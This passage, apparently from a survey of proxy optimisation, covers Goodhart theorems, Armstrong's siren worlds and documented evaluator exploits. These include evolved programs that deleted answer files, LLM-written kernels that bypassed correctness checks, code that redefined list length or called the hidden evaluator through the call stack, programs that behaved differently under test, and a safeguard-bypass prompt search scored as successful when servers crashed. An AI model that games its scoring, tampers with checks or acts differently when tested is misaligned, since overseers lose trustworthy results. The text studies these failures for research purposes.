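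This theorem alone does not show that the outcome is bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y and the score is y. The search drives x to its minimum, but each unit of x lost allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The highest score and the highest true value therefore occur at the same state.

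Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level u, consider all feasible states with a true value of at least u, ignoring the lower limits on the attributes. The condition is that this set is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. The theorem states that this condition holds for every u if and only if, for every u, optimising every score of the kind described eventually brings the true value to u or below, provided that at least one attribute the score omits can fall low enough.

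Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra true value from spending one more unit of resources on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and V and C satisfy some further technical assumptions.

Whether the search loses value, and how much, depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the score is x. The search starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4. If y cannot go below 0, the search ends near (4.25, 0), which is worth slightly more than the start. If y could fall to −1, the final state would be worth about 3.3, and if it could fall to −10, about −5.7. The theorem covers all three cases, but it guarantees only that, for a loss of any given size, some lower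 limit is low enough to cause it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and a resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. When the score includes only revenue and engagement, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Scoring any other pair of attributes also leads to a loss in the end. If the score is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, the search ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A balanced system with 5 of each attribute would be worth 20. The loss is serious but limited, because in this example the resource limit keeps every attribute between −10 and 10.

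Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than −100, for example, then the set of feasible states worth at least −100 includes every feasible state, and it is unbounded because attributes can be arbitrarily low. But replacing x + y with an increasing function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1 does not change the order of the states. The optimiser still takes the same path to the same poor state, although the theorem no longer applies.

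He instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some attribute missing from the score starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, optimisation then ends in a state worse than the start. The condition depends only on how states rank, so it applies whether or not the true value has a lower limit. In the robot example, a design with zero durability is worth at most 3.16. The condition therefore fails for a search that starts at (1, 1), which is worth 2, and holds for one that starts at (4, 4), which is worth 4.

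Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since most of what has to be shown is that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing the attribute completely. But it is more practical for designers than compactness, because they can ask whether the product would be worse than it is now if an unmeasured quality fell to its minimum. They can't use either condition to predict how soon the decline begins, because the model doesn't specify how the optimiser moves.

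### Freezing variables or changing the score

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose stopping the optimiser from changing any attribute the score omits. If the designers fix durability at 1, a search for speed ends at (9, 1), where the true value is 4. Designers could then use a score that equals the true value on every state the search can reach, so that any gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. The search may still miss the best state, as it does here. Designers would also find it hard to freeze attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the omitted attributes to be numerous and mostly unknown.

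Another remedy is to change the score as the search goes on. This guarantees nothing if the optimiser can be wasteful, since it might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning roughly that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as needed to increase one in the score. They show that if the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the score also improve the true value.

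At (9, 1), for example, one more unit of speed would add about 1/6 to the true value, and one more unit of durability would add about 1/2. Designers who know this can switch the score from speed to durability. The search then trades speed for durability, and they stop it at (5, 5), where one more unit of either would add the same amount. If they stop it too late, the search continues towards (0, 10), which is as bad as (10, 0).

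Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the score includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser must leave all others unchanged. If V is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that returns diminish and costs do not, the process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute at some stage and knowing how much each one contributes to the true value. People who could do that would have little need for a simplified score. He suggests a less demanding policy of stopping when the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better score. This would end the speed search at (9, 1), but someone outside the search has to notice the decline. Neth concedes that this is hard when effects are delayed or other events also change the true value.

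### Scores that include every variable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only what Neth calls *subset proxies*, scores that omit some attributes. Neth notes that a score could also include every attribute but combine them wrongly, for instance by weighting two attributes equally because nobody knows the right weights. Or it could measure something people don't care about but that usually accompanies what they want. The first theorem still applies to this last kind of score, since its proof doesn't use the assumption that the true value rises with every attribute.

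Cross and colleagues examine scores that rise with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rate. In the robot example, the score 1.01x₁ + x₂ gives durability nearly the same weight as speed, yet its highest value is at (10, 0), where the search also ended when durability was missing from the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, even a slightly higher weight on speed means that trading away all the durability raises the score.

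Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible set is bounded, unlimited optimisation of a score that rises with every attribute can bring the true value to v or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth v or less. For the robot, the frontier is the line x₁ + x₂ = 10, and its worst points are the two ends, worth 3.16 each. Optimising such a score can therefore produce a lopsided robot but never one at (0, 0), which is neither fast nor durable. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent meant to balance the number of meals it serves against customer satisfaction. A score can rise with both and still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

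They also prove results for scores that are correct almost everywhere. They call a score *catastrophic* if, as optimising power grows without limit, the average true value falls to its lowest possible level for every optimiser that meets their definition. In the finite version, there are |X| states, the score and the true value both lie between 0 and 1, and the designers can guarantee only that the two differ on at most a fraction β of states. If no state has a true value of 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic score exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, meaning that the guarantee allows the score to be wrong on at least one state.

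In the proof, the worst state gets a score of 1 and all other scores stay correct. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Catastrophic score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
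| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four scores are right, but the crash has the highest score. A guarantee against this would have to allow no errors in any of the four states. Twenty switches have over a million possible settings, and one wrong score is still enough to cause the same failure.

If the true value takes at least three levels and some states are perfect, with a true value of 1, the threshold rises to the number of perfect states plus one, divided by |X|. For a score to be catastrophic, every perfect state must then also be scored below 1, because otherwise a perfect state could tie with the worst one for the top score. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, the error rate has to reach 10.1%. The threshold is higher only because no score can exceed 1. If a faulty score could be 2, one error would again be enough.

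In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional box, and the score and the true value are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The designers can guarantee that the two rarely differ by more than a small tolerance when they test random states. A catastrophic score still exists, however strict they make the tolerance and the permitted failure rate. To construct one, Cross and colleagues trim the highest and lowest values slightly, so that no ordinary state scores 1, and add a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. They also add a thin dip to 0 elsewhere, so that the score still covers the full range. By narrowing the spike, they can make the chance that a random test hits it as small as they like.

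These existence results show that a catastrophic score can pass a given test, but not how often such scores arise in practice. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, call the spike construction unnatural, and expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the scores that designers or training processes produce, and the model does not include one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are stronger in this respect because, if their assumptions hold, they apply to every score that omits an attribute.

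The results also assume that optimising power goes to infinity, but a real search may never find the spike. In a box with ten dimensions, a spike at most a tenth as wide as the box occupies less than one part in ten billion of the volume. Best-of-n with uniform draws would therefore need more than ten billion draws to have a good chance of hitting it. An evolution strategy could do even worse, because the score outside the spike follows the true value, which leads the search away from the worst state. A shared limit on resources is a more practical danger, because each small step towards a bad state raises the score.

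### Searching over possible futures

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong described a similar danger for searches over possible futures that use human approval as the score. In his thought experiment, a malicious AI can only describe future worlds, each with an honest plan for bringing it about. People inspect the descriptions and choose a world. They can ask questions, compute summaries and investigate anything that looks odd, but their checks are much simpler than a whole world. The AI can therefore design a *siren world*, which passes every check but contains as much suffering as possible where the inspectors do not look.

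If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search over all possible worlds can find one even if no malicious AI designed it. Armstrong also describes *marketing worlds*, which rank highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors. He compares a group of independently happy people with a group of puppets whose owner can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets can score higher on any test of happiness, because real people do other things besides showing how happy they are. Adding more tests does not solve the problem, because the search then selects worlds that pass the new tests too.

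Good worlds might well outnumber siren worlds, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery. But a search that returns the highest-ranked world can return a siren world even if they are very rare. Armstrong therefore suggests choosing at random among worlds that the inspectors find acceptable, or searching fewer worlds. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to only about 33 million worlds, which are unlikely to include a marketing world unless one of the options is itself an optimiser for approval.

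One critic asked why a narrower search, one that selects more strictly for approval, should turn up a higher proportion of bad worlds. Armstrong replied that the search returns only the top-ranked world, so what matters is whether the sample contains at least one acceptable world and no deceptive ones, rather than the proportion of bad worlds. Suppose that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive (a siren or marketing world). A sample of 10¹⁰² worlds contains about 100 acceptable ones and has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of containing a deceptive one. A sample of 10¹²² worlds almost certainly contains both kinds, and a deceptive one ranks first.

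The reply is correct given these numbers, and the reasoning is the same as for a rare bug. It would fail if deceptive worlds were more common than acceptable ones, since no sample size would then be likely to include acceptable worlds but no deceptive ones. Armstrong also agreed that taking the first world that passes inspection would be better. With the same frequencies, the chance that a deceptive world comes up before an acceptable one is about 10⁻²⁰, and the search continues until it finds a world that passes.

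The critic also raised an objection that the reply does not answer. If the ranking of worlds that already seem acceptable is uncorrelated with their true value, the highest-ranked world is on average as good as a random one of them. Human approval and true value may well be highest in different worlds, but that alone does not make the top-ranked world worse than average.

Raising a score can worsen the variables it leaves out when they share limited resources with the variables it measures. Another participant in the debate argued that real improvements become harder to find as a world gets better, while human biases remain about as easy to exploit, so at some point it becomes easier to improve appearances at the expense of substance. The robot example has a similar tradeoff. If a design is acceptable when its speed is at least 9, a random acceptable design is worth about 3.59 on average,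 while the fastest is worth 3.16 because a speed of 10 leaves no weight for durability. Whether possible futures involve such a tradeoff depends on how much a world has to give up to look better to its inspectors, which Armstrong's argument does not establish.

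## Bugs and loopholes found by evolved designs and programs

A black-box optimiser maximises whatever number the scoring program returns, faults included. The vibrating soft robots owed their speed to such a fault, and researchers have described many similar cases. The faults sit in four places:

- the arithmetic, because a computer stores numbers with limited size and precision and replaces continuous calculations with small steps
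- the simulated physics, whose rules for forces and collisions may be wrong in unusual situations
- the test harness, which is the code that sets up a trial, runs the candidate and turns the result into a score
- the physical hardware, if the trial uses a real device whose surroundings affect the result.

Lehman and colleagues collected most of the older cases by asking researchers who work with evolutionary search for first-hand accounts.

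### Numerical error

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write control software for a system that slows aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to bring it to a smooth stop. Controllers scored highly if they put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The search algorithm appeared to have no bug, but the simulator could not handle very large forces. The controllers were creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated no stress. (An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0.)

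This overflow is worse than a random error of the same size. It happens only when the force is enormous, so every controller that benefits from it is terrible, and selecting for high scores favours these controllers.

Karl Sims had a different numerical problem with the simulated creatures he evolved in the 1990s. They were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. When he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each new position and velocity as if speeds and forces stayed constant during a time step. This works well for ordinary movement, but errors can build up when movement is fast.

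A weight on a spring shows how such errors create energy. With time step h and angular frequency ω, Euler's method replaces the position x by x + h·v and the velocity v by v − h·ω²·x. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by exactly 1 + h²ω². If hω is 0.01, the spring gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps. A spring that oscillates ten times as fast gains about 170% over the same number of steps, so fast twitching can produce energy from nothing in a simulator like this.

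An evaluator that checks a continuous condition at only a limited number of points also leaves a loophole. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited such evaluators. For instance, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only on a grid. The function 0.01 − sin²(100πx) equals 0.01 at every multiple of 0.01, so it passes a test at those points, but it drops to −0.99 halfway between them.

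### Simulated physics

Sims also tried to evolve jumping. Some of his creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he fixed this and the swimming bug, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The developers of NERO, a video game in which players train robots by evolution, found a similar bug. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls by exploiting a little-known fault in the game engine.

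A physical model that is reliable for ordinary cases can still fail in a search. William Punch worked with physicists looking for new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. They had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the score was the energy it calculated. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next search found low energies that violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. Physicists had presumably never used the model on such arrangements, because they would not have proposed them.

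A team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolution strategy to the Atari game Q\*bert, using the game's points as the score. One evolved player completed the first level through a particular sequence of actions, after which the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the points kept rising while the player moved around with no apparent aim. The best known score had been about 24,000, and this player reached nearly a million. Q\*bert's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

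### The test harness

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs other programs. Its user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate repair scores one point for every test it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always outputs an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers that are out of order.

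In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Writing the score as U(x) assumes that it depends only on the candidate x, but here one candidate's behaviour changed the scores of all the others. A third project limited the processor time that a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

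A trial's set-up can contain a loophole even if the physics is correct. Sims first scored walking creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. Their height gave them potential energy at the start of each trial, so Sims changed the trial to release that energy before the measurement began.

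Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by how high its centre of gravity rose, and some of the creatures that evolved were towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block got from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air, for a score nearly ten times as high as before.

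Evolved programs may also behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-replicating programs from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, as in the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes carry out the tasks that sped up their replication, so a mutant that carried them out half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

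### Physical hardware

Testing candidates on a real device avoids simulation errors, but the score then measures performance only on that device and in those conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be reconfigured, to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Thompson also disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but performance got worse. The circuit apparently used subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts.

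In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve a transistor circuit that oscillates. They scored circuits on the signal at the output. Some high-scoring circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of generating their own oscillation. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Lehman and colleagues count Thompson's circuit as an unexpected but valid solution, not as an exploit. That is reasonable if the goal was a circuit for that particular chip, but not if the design was meant for a thousand chips. The radio is harder to defend as a valid solution, since it would stop working if someone switched off the computers.

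### Program search with language models

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines a language model with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that outside analysis failed to confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then acknowledged that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code.

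Mathematicians have had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it in three months. One reported a program, written by the language model, that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python's built-in length function calls a method defined by the object's class, so an evaluator that measures such a list receives whatever number the program specifies. Before an experiment started, a second language model checked its set-up for known loopholes. This caught many problems, but exploits still commonly appeared during the runs.

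Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best probe performance. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement was partly luck, because a probe's measured error varies with the random seed used in training and the search kept designs that got favourable seeds. This is an example of the optimiser's curse and did not involve a bug.

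The team found an actual exploit in the other search, which looked for prompts that would get past the safeguards. Some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The team then changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, traced two failures to a few missing characters. A language model stores a key and a value for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt, and for long prompts this KV cache takes up a lot of memory. The researchers searched for programs that choose which entries to discard, and scored each program by how well the model still did on a set of tests. Two of the four runs in one set ended with programs that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. That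 looked suspiciously close to 95.7, the score with the complete cache.

The programs had discarded nothing. The original code put the k best entries last and kept only those, using the expression [-k:]. An edit had removed this expression, and the evaluator did not check how many entries the programs returned. With the expression restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

The same exploit appeared in another run, in a part of the code marked as off limits. The search software did not enforce the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them. At iteration 1,073 the best program was legitimate and scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264 a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it, scoring about 95.6.

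Benchmarks for comparing search methods can have loopholes too. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on a task in which a program schedules database transactions so that they finish quickly. The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is 10⁶/(1 + total time). The evaluator checks that a schedule lists no transaction twice, but not that it includes all of them.

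| Method | Best score from 40 runs | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

Only EvoX's best program completes the whole task, yet it ranks last. AdaEvolve also has the highest average score per run, 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. Two of its 40 runs ended with a program that schedules only one transaction per workload. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

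*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examines the evaluators for five tasks. Three of them accept programs that skip most of the task. In another task, Cloudcast, programs have to find a cheap way to send data across a cloud network. The simulator calculates the price from link data that the program submits rather than from the network given in the task. A program can therefore make its plan look cheap by submitting false data, and rerunning it gives the same wrong price.

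Exploits do not always have conspicuous scores. Removing one of these Cloudcast programs lowered the reported result for EvoX only from 1.08 to 1.05.

### What a language model adds to the search

*Blind mutation* changes a candidate at random, without knowledge of code or tests. A language model has learnt from large amounts of code, including evaluation code, so it can propose exploits that need several correct steps at once. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a Cloudcast program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash that searched the call stack, the list of functions currently running, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It tried to use those functions to score different plans so that it could return the best one. Random edits would hardly ever produce such a program. It may return a cheap plan, but it is useless where there is no evaluator to call.

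This was possible because the candidate is a program that runs alongside the evaluator, so it can inspect information the search never receives.

A small change in how often the proposer suggests an exploit can decide whether the search finds it. If one blind mutation in ten million produces a particular exploit, a run of 10,000 proposals has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If a language model proposes the exploit once in a thousand attempts, the same run is practically certain to find it. But the model also proposes good programs far more often than blind mutation does, and a search that needs fewer proposals has fewer chances to come across an exploit. The risk therefore depends on how much the model raises the rate of exploits compared with the rate of good programs.

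None of these studies ran blind mutation and a language model against the same faulty evaluator, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bäuerle and colleagues have the impression from interviews and logs that language models make the exploits particularly ingenious. GenProg's empty lists and deleted files show that a search can find loopholes in tests without a language model's knowledge. The KV-cache exploit did not need that knowledge either, because deleting five characters is the kind of edit blind mutation makes.

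A language model's knowledge might also make some exploits rarer because, unlike blind mutation, the model can read a comment that marks code as off limits. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before they answer, because they expect such models to follow a rule that the software does not enforce, but they did not test this.

Training could make models more likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and a related model trained further by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one family of models on one benchmark, and the survey calls the evidence only suggestive.

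Once a search has found an exploit, selection can make it more common. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) point out that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that later programs inherit it. This happened in the worst transaction-scheduling run in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. The 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. In best-of-n, each draw is independent, so an exploit can be chosen as the final answer but does not affect the other candidates.

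### How often searches find exploits

Nobody can use the older cases to calculate how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues picked the 32 most striking of 90 submissions and there is no record of how many searches ran without incident. Their collection could also understate the problem, since researchers usually fix the bug, repeat the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners to find out how common the problem is. For AlphaEvolve, Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits frequent and Kramár and colleagues call surprising failures common, but neither group gives a count.

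A few studies do give numbers, though they count different things.

| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oved and colleagues | 2 of 40 | AdaEvolve runs whose best program scheduled one transaction per workload |
| Poudel and colleagues | 2 of 4 | Runs in one set whose best program kept the whole cache |
| *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* | 3 of 5 | Evaluators that accept programs which skip most of the task |

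The samples are too small to give precise rates. If every AdaEvolve run had the same chance of ending in that exploit, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be 0.6% to 17%. For the KV-cache runs, it would be 7% to 93%. Small studies can also miss an exploit. A random sample of three of the 40 AdaEvolve runs would include neither of the two bad ones about 85% of the time.

*EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining such figures into a single rate, because fooling a learned score, passing visible tests without solving the problem and tampering with the test environment are different mechanisms. It also asks researchers to state how much opportunity a model had to read the tests or scoring code. *EvilGenie* (2025), for example, modifies problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, to make exploits possible. A rate measured on these problems shows how often models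 use an available loophole, but not how often ordinary evaluators have loopholes.

### Surprises that people welcomed

Some solutions that look like exploits are useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to its legs or motors, so they used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits from which the damaged robot could choose. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination of chosen features, which here were the fractions of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground. The search found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

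Even this gait depended on a gap in the measurement. The robot starts on its feet, so it meets the condition only because the evaluation ignores the first few tenths of a second. The researchers left that period out on purpose, to measure the steady gait and not the starting position. The high score still reflected a useful gait, because a robot with damaged feet could use it.

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two earlier designs, thought likely to be optimal, by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Like the elbow-walking gait, the lens system satisfied the written rules in a way that nobody had foreseen. People can use the gait but not the lens system, and neither score measured whether people could use the result.

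Researchers have also suspected exploits that did not exist. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which of several input signals to pass on. The solutions had fewer rules than seemed possible, so his team tested them on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring, but the solutions were always correct. They needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. They might fail in software that used a different order, much as Thompson's circuit failed at other temperatures.

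A good solution can hide a bug in the simulator. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and after a change to the simulator the search took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The fault did not show in the final result, and the researchers found it by watching how the arm moved.

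Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by small corrections, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Further study showed that the spinning robots still worked at higher speeds, where the expected design could not adjust quickly enough. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. A designer might have rejected the spinning robots because they looked inefficient.

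## Searching against a learned score, and making that score pessimistic

When one evaluation takes hours of simulation or weeks of laboratory work, engineers often fit a model, called a *surrogate*, to past evaluations and search against it instead. Even if the real evaluation has no bugs, the surrogate can only estimate the scores of untested candidates, and a search tends to pick candidates whose estimates are much too high.

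### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures that image classifiers assign to a category with high confidence. One classifier recognised handwritten digits and misclassified fewer than 1% of its test images. The other, AlexNet, had learned from 1.3 million photographs to recognise 1,000 categories of object. A picture's score was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to a given category. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking gait, kept the highest-scoring picture for each category.

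Within 50 generations, every run produced a picture resembling static for each of the ten digits, which the digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. When the search changed pixel values individually, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories had a picture with at least 99%. When small pattern-making networks generated the pictures, as similar networks had generated the soft robots, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. People would not have recognised the objects in these pictures either.

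Many of the pictures did contain something typical of their category. The starfish picture, for example, had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. These colours help to separate starfish from other categories in real photographs. The training data presumably included few pictures with these colours and no starfish, so training would rarely have penalised relying on the colours alone.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling pictures to the training data as a separate category and trained a new network. In the digit experiments, the new network learned to recognise those pictures, but the search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

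### Accurate on test data, wrong at the maximum

Suppose a robot's leg length x can be anywhere from 0 to 6, and its score is U(x) = 6x − x². The best length is 3, which scores 9. The engineers don't know this formula. They have tested only lengths between 0 and 1, where the curve is almost straight, and they fit the line 5x + 1/6. On new robots with leg lengths in that range, the line explains 99.7% of the variation in the scores. But a search over all lengths from 0 to 6 returns 6, where the line predicts about 30 and the real score is 0.

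Engineers usually check a model on *held-out data*, examples they kept out of training. Held-out data normally come from the same range as the training data, so this check is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be on the candidates a search will try.

A good result on the full range of candidates would not be enough either. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate can explain arbitrarily close to 100% of the variation and still rank the worst candidate first. As with the rare bug, one overrated candidate among very many is enough. Average error also does not show the direction of mistakes. Overrating the worst candidate by 10 points may lead to its selection, while underrating it by 10 points gives the same mean squared error and does no harm.

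The optimiser's curse is limited if errors average zero and have a similar spread for every candidate. The expected over-prediction for the top-ranked of N candidates then grows slowly, no faster than √(ln N). In the robot example, the over-prediction grows much faster, roughly with the square of the leg length, because the errors outside the tested range are all in the same direction.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call a failure of this kind an "optimization illusion". They design inductors, small coils on a chip, for very-high-frequency circuits. A full electromagnetic simulation of each layout is slow, and in one comparison a genetic algorithm took about 29 hours, while a search using learned models took about two minutes. The illusion occurs when the learned model predicts that a layout will meet the target almost perfectly, but the layout misses it by a wide margin in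 the simulation, even though the model did well on held-out layouts. Song and colleagues attribute this to searches that leave the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of what an inductor can do. They add simulated examples from poorly covered regions, penalise layouts the model is unsure about, and run a full simulation of the final layout. If it fails, they restart or refine the search.

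Ma and Zhao recommend testing the candidates that the surrogate selects rather than random ones. Suppose an engineer always picks the candidate with the highest prediction from a pool of 1,000, and wants 95% confidence that this pick is badly overrated less than 5% of the time. She has that confidence if she repeats the selection on 59 fresh pools, evaluates each winner and finds none badly overrated. If she tested random candidates instead, she would have to show that fewer than 1 in 20,000 are badly overrated, because any of the 1,000 in a pool might become the winner. That would take about 60,000 evaluations without a failure.

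In tests with 432 surrogates, the results of auditing selected candidates had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with search quality at the larger audit budgets. The share of variation explained was a much less reliable guide to search quality, with a correlation as low as 0.33.

### What a real evaluation can correct

If Û(x) is the surrogate's prediction, its difference from the true value has two parts:

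Û − V = (Û − U) + (U − V).

The difference Û − U is the *surrogate error*, a mistake about the score. The difference U − V is the score's own error E, which would remain even if the surrogate were perfect. A real evaluation returns U, so it can correct the surrogate error for that candidate. For example, testing a robot with legs of length 6 returns 0, which shows that the prediction of 30 was wrong.

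But a real evaluation does not reveal V. If a search runs the simulator on one of the vibrating soft robots, it gets the same inflated distance as before. The surrogate then correctly predicts that vibrating bodies score well and guides the search towards more of them.

Whether a mistake is an error in the surrogate or in the real evaluation depends on what counts as the real evaluation. In the fooling-image experiments, the classifier's confidence was itself the score, so running the classifier again would only have repeated the mistake. If the real evaluation had been a person looking at the picture, the same mistake would have been a surrogate error, and the person would have corrected it immediately. The same problem arises with a reward model when people optimise its output and nobody reads the answers.

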